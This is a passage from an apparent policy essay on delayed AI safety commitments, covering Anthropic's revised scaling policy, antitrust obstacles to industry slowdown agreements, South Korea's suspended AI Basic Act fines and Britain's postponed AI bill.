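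*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a defence against the charge of breaking its own policy, but the Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do. The text does let companies change their approach, but a promise not to release a dangerous model looks more like the goal than the approach.

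Dropping the pause was a partial repeal rather than a delay, and Anthropic was open about it. The company also added things that outsiders can check, such as regular risk reports and a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of these goals on 6 October 2026, ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027. The goal was a better method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

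### Does competition law stop companies from agreeing on limits?

If no company will stop alone, an agreement among them seems to be the answer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that rivals could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

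On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Four consumers brought the case and based it on the companies' public statements, including those of Amodei and Altman about the waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

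Some agreements carry a real legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that jointly decided to release weaker or fewer products would be restricting what customers can buy. Good intentions may not protect them. An engineers' association argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

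There is also good reason for the law to be strict, because rivals who agree on the pace of a technology may slow down safety as well. The Justice Department, for example, once accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. Their charge about motive is hard to prove, but a broad exemption would benefit the market leaders.

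Most specialists seem to favour something smaller than a formal antitrust exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, a lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

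Several steps need no waiver:

- A company can act alone. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- Companies can warn one another of dangers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying new abilities.
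- They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.
- They can lobby together for a law that limits them all. American courts protect joint petitions to the government, even when competitors make them.

Legislation could remove the obstacle altogether, because companies that obey a legal limit do not have to agree on one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with compulsory audits and "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who have much the same access as its employees. A party that cites a constraint ought to do this kind of work.

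Competition law therefore constrains private agreements to cap the abilities of AI models, but it does not excuse a company for failing to publish a framework, admit evaluators or hold back its own product. An antitrust waiver would also not be enough for the pause that Anthropic and OpenAI have described. The Future of Life Institute notes that the two companies would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company had defined what would start or end such a pause, although American antitrust law did not prevent them from doing so.

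### South Korea's suspended fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act works more like a promise than a law during the science ministry's grace period. Parliament passed the Act in December 2024, so companies had about a year to prepare before the grace period began.

The ministry chose to suspend fines and most investigations. The Act doesn't set a date for this, so the ministry can extend the suspension past January 2027 or end it without asking parliament.

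Confusion about which systems count as high-impact is a fair reason to delay fines until the ministry has revised its criteria, but not to delay investigations. Inspectors could have examined how companies label artificial content, sent warnings and learned which guidelines were unclear, much as American airport staff warned travellers without a REAL ID before they faced consequences for not having one. A year without investigations leaves the ministry with a record of questions to its help desk, but much less knowledge of what companies do.

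The delay has been principled for duties that depend on the missing criteria. It would remain principled if the ministry announced that fines will begin, say, three months after it publishes those criteria. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI is simpler, and the ministry could start enforcing it in clear cases in January.

Even the largest fine is trivial for a company like Google, so suspending fines matters more to small firms. Large firms have more to fear from an investigation and an order to change a product than from a fine.

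### Britain's missing bill

On the day of the Seoul agreement, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for compulsory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to the magazine's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The article also cites a report that three of four developers had not yet given the government's AI Safety Institute the early access to models they had agreed to at the Bletchley summit.

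The Labour Party's manifesto of June 2024 went further, promising "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won the election with a majority of more than 170 seats, but the new government kept postponing a bill.

| When | What ministers said or the press reported |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but named no AI bill |
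| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised a law within the next year to make voluntary testing agreements binding |
| February 2025 | A bill planned for the end of 2024 would not appear before the summer, partly because ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration |
| June 2025 | A larger bill would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, in 2026 |

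In December 2026 British law still contains no such requirements.

None of these reasons is strong. A government with that majority could pass a short bill. Aligning with Washington makes sense only if Washington is moving towards a rule, and in 2025 the administration was trying to stop the states from making any. The dispute over whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted work is difficult, but ministers chose to tie the safety rules to it. They could have legislated first on the testing agreements, which companies had already accepted in principle.

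The government may have decided that binding rules would drive away investment, a position it could defend in Parliament. But it is stalling as long as it maintains the promise without setting a date.

### The eight questions, and the difference a penalty makes

| | Missing Seoul frameworks | Joint limits on the pace of AI | South Korea's fines | Britain's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation intact? | On paper | Too vague to say | Yes | Blurred, as the plan grew |
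| Specific constraint that outsiders can check? | No | Yes, for a private agreement | Partly | No |
| Self-made? | Yes | The law is not, the rivalry is | Largely | Largely |
| Work to remove it? | No public sign | Yes, proposals for legislation | Yes | Little on safety duties |
| Feasible parts in force? | Only at IBM and Samsung, in part | Some, such as evaluators | Duties apply, but few checks | No, only voluntary testing |
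| Ends by itself? | No | No | No | No |
| Who bears the risk? | The public | The public | People who use or are judged by AI | The public |
| Date moved before? | Missed, and never reset in most cases | No date to move | Not yet | Yes, at least twice |

None of the four delays ends by itself. When missing a deadline carries no penalty, nobody has to ask for more time. American carmakers had to apply for their extra year and prove that they needed it, and the European Union had to amend a law and publish its reasons. Mistral could miss the Paris deadline without permission, so it never had to name an obstacle that others could examine.

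xAI's record gives a rough idea of what a penalty adds. The company finished its Seoul framework six months late. But xAI's revised framework of December 2025, which states that it complies with California's new law, carries the date 30 December, two days before that law took effect. One company is not much evidence, and the second document was easier to write because the first already existed.

Penalties can also make companies promise less. To comply with California's law, Anthropic wrote a separate document instead of submitting its voluntary policy. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to follow, so a legislature that adds penalties also has to say what the rules must contain.

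Public attention can partly substitute for a penalty, at least for a while. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. Of the ten signatories that missed the deadline, only two published a framework in the following ten months. The governments that host these summits could keep up the pressure with little effort by asking each late company for a written reason and a new date, and publishing the answers before they send the next invitations.
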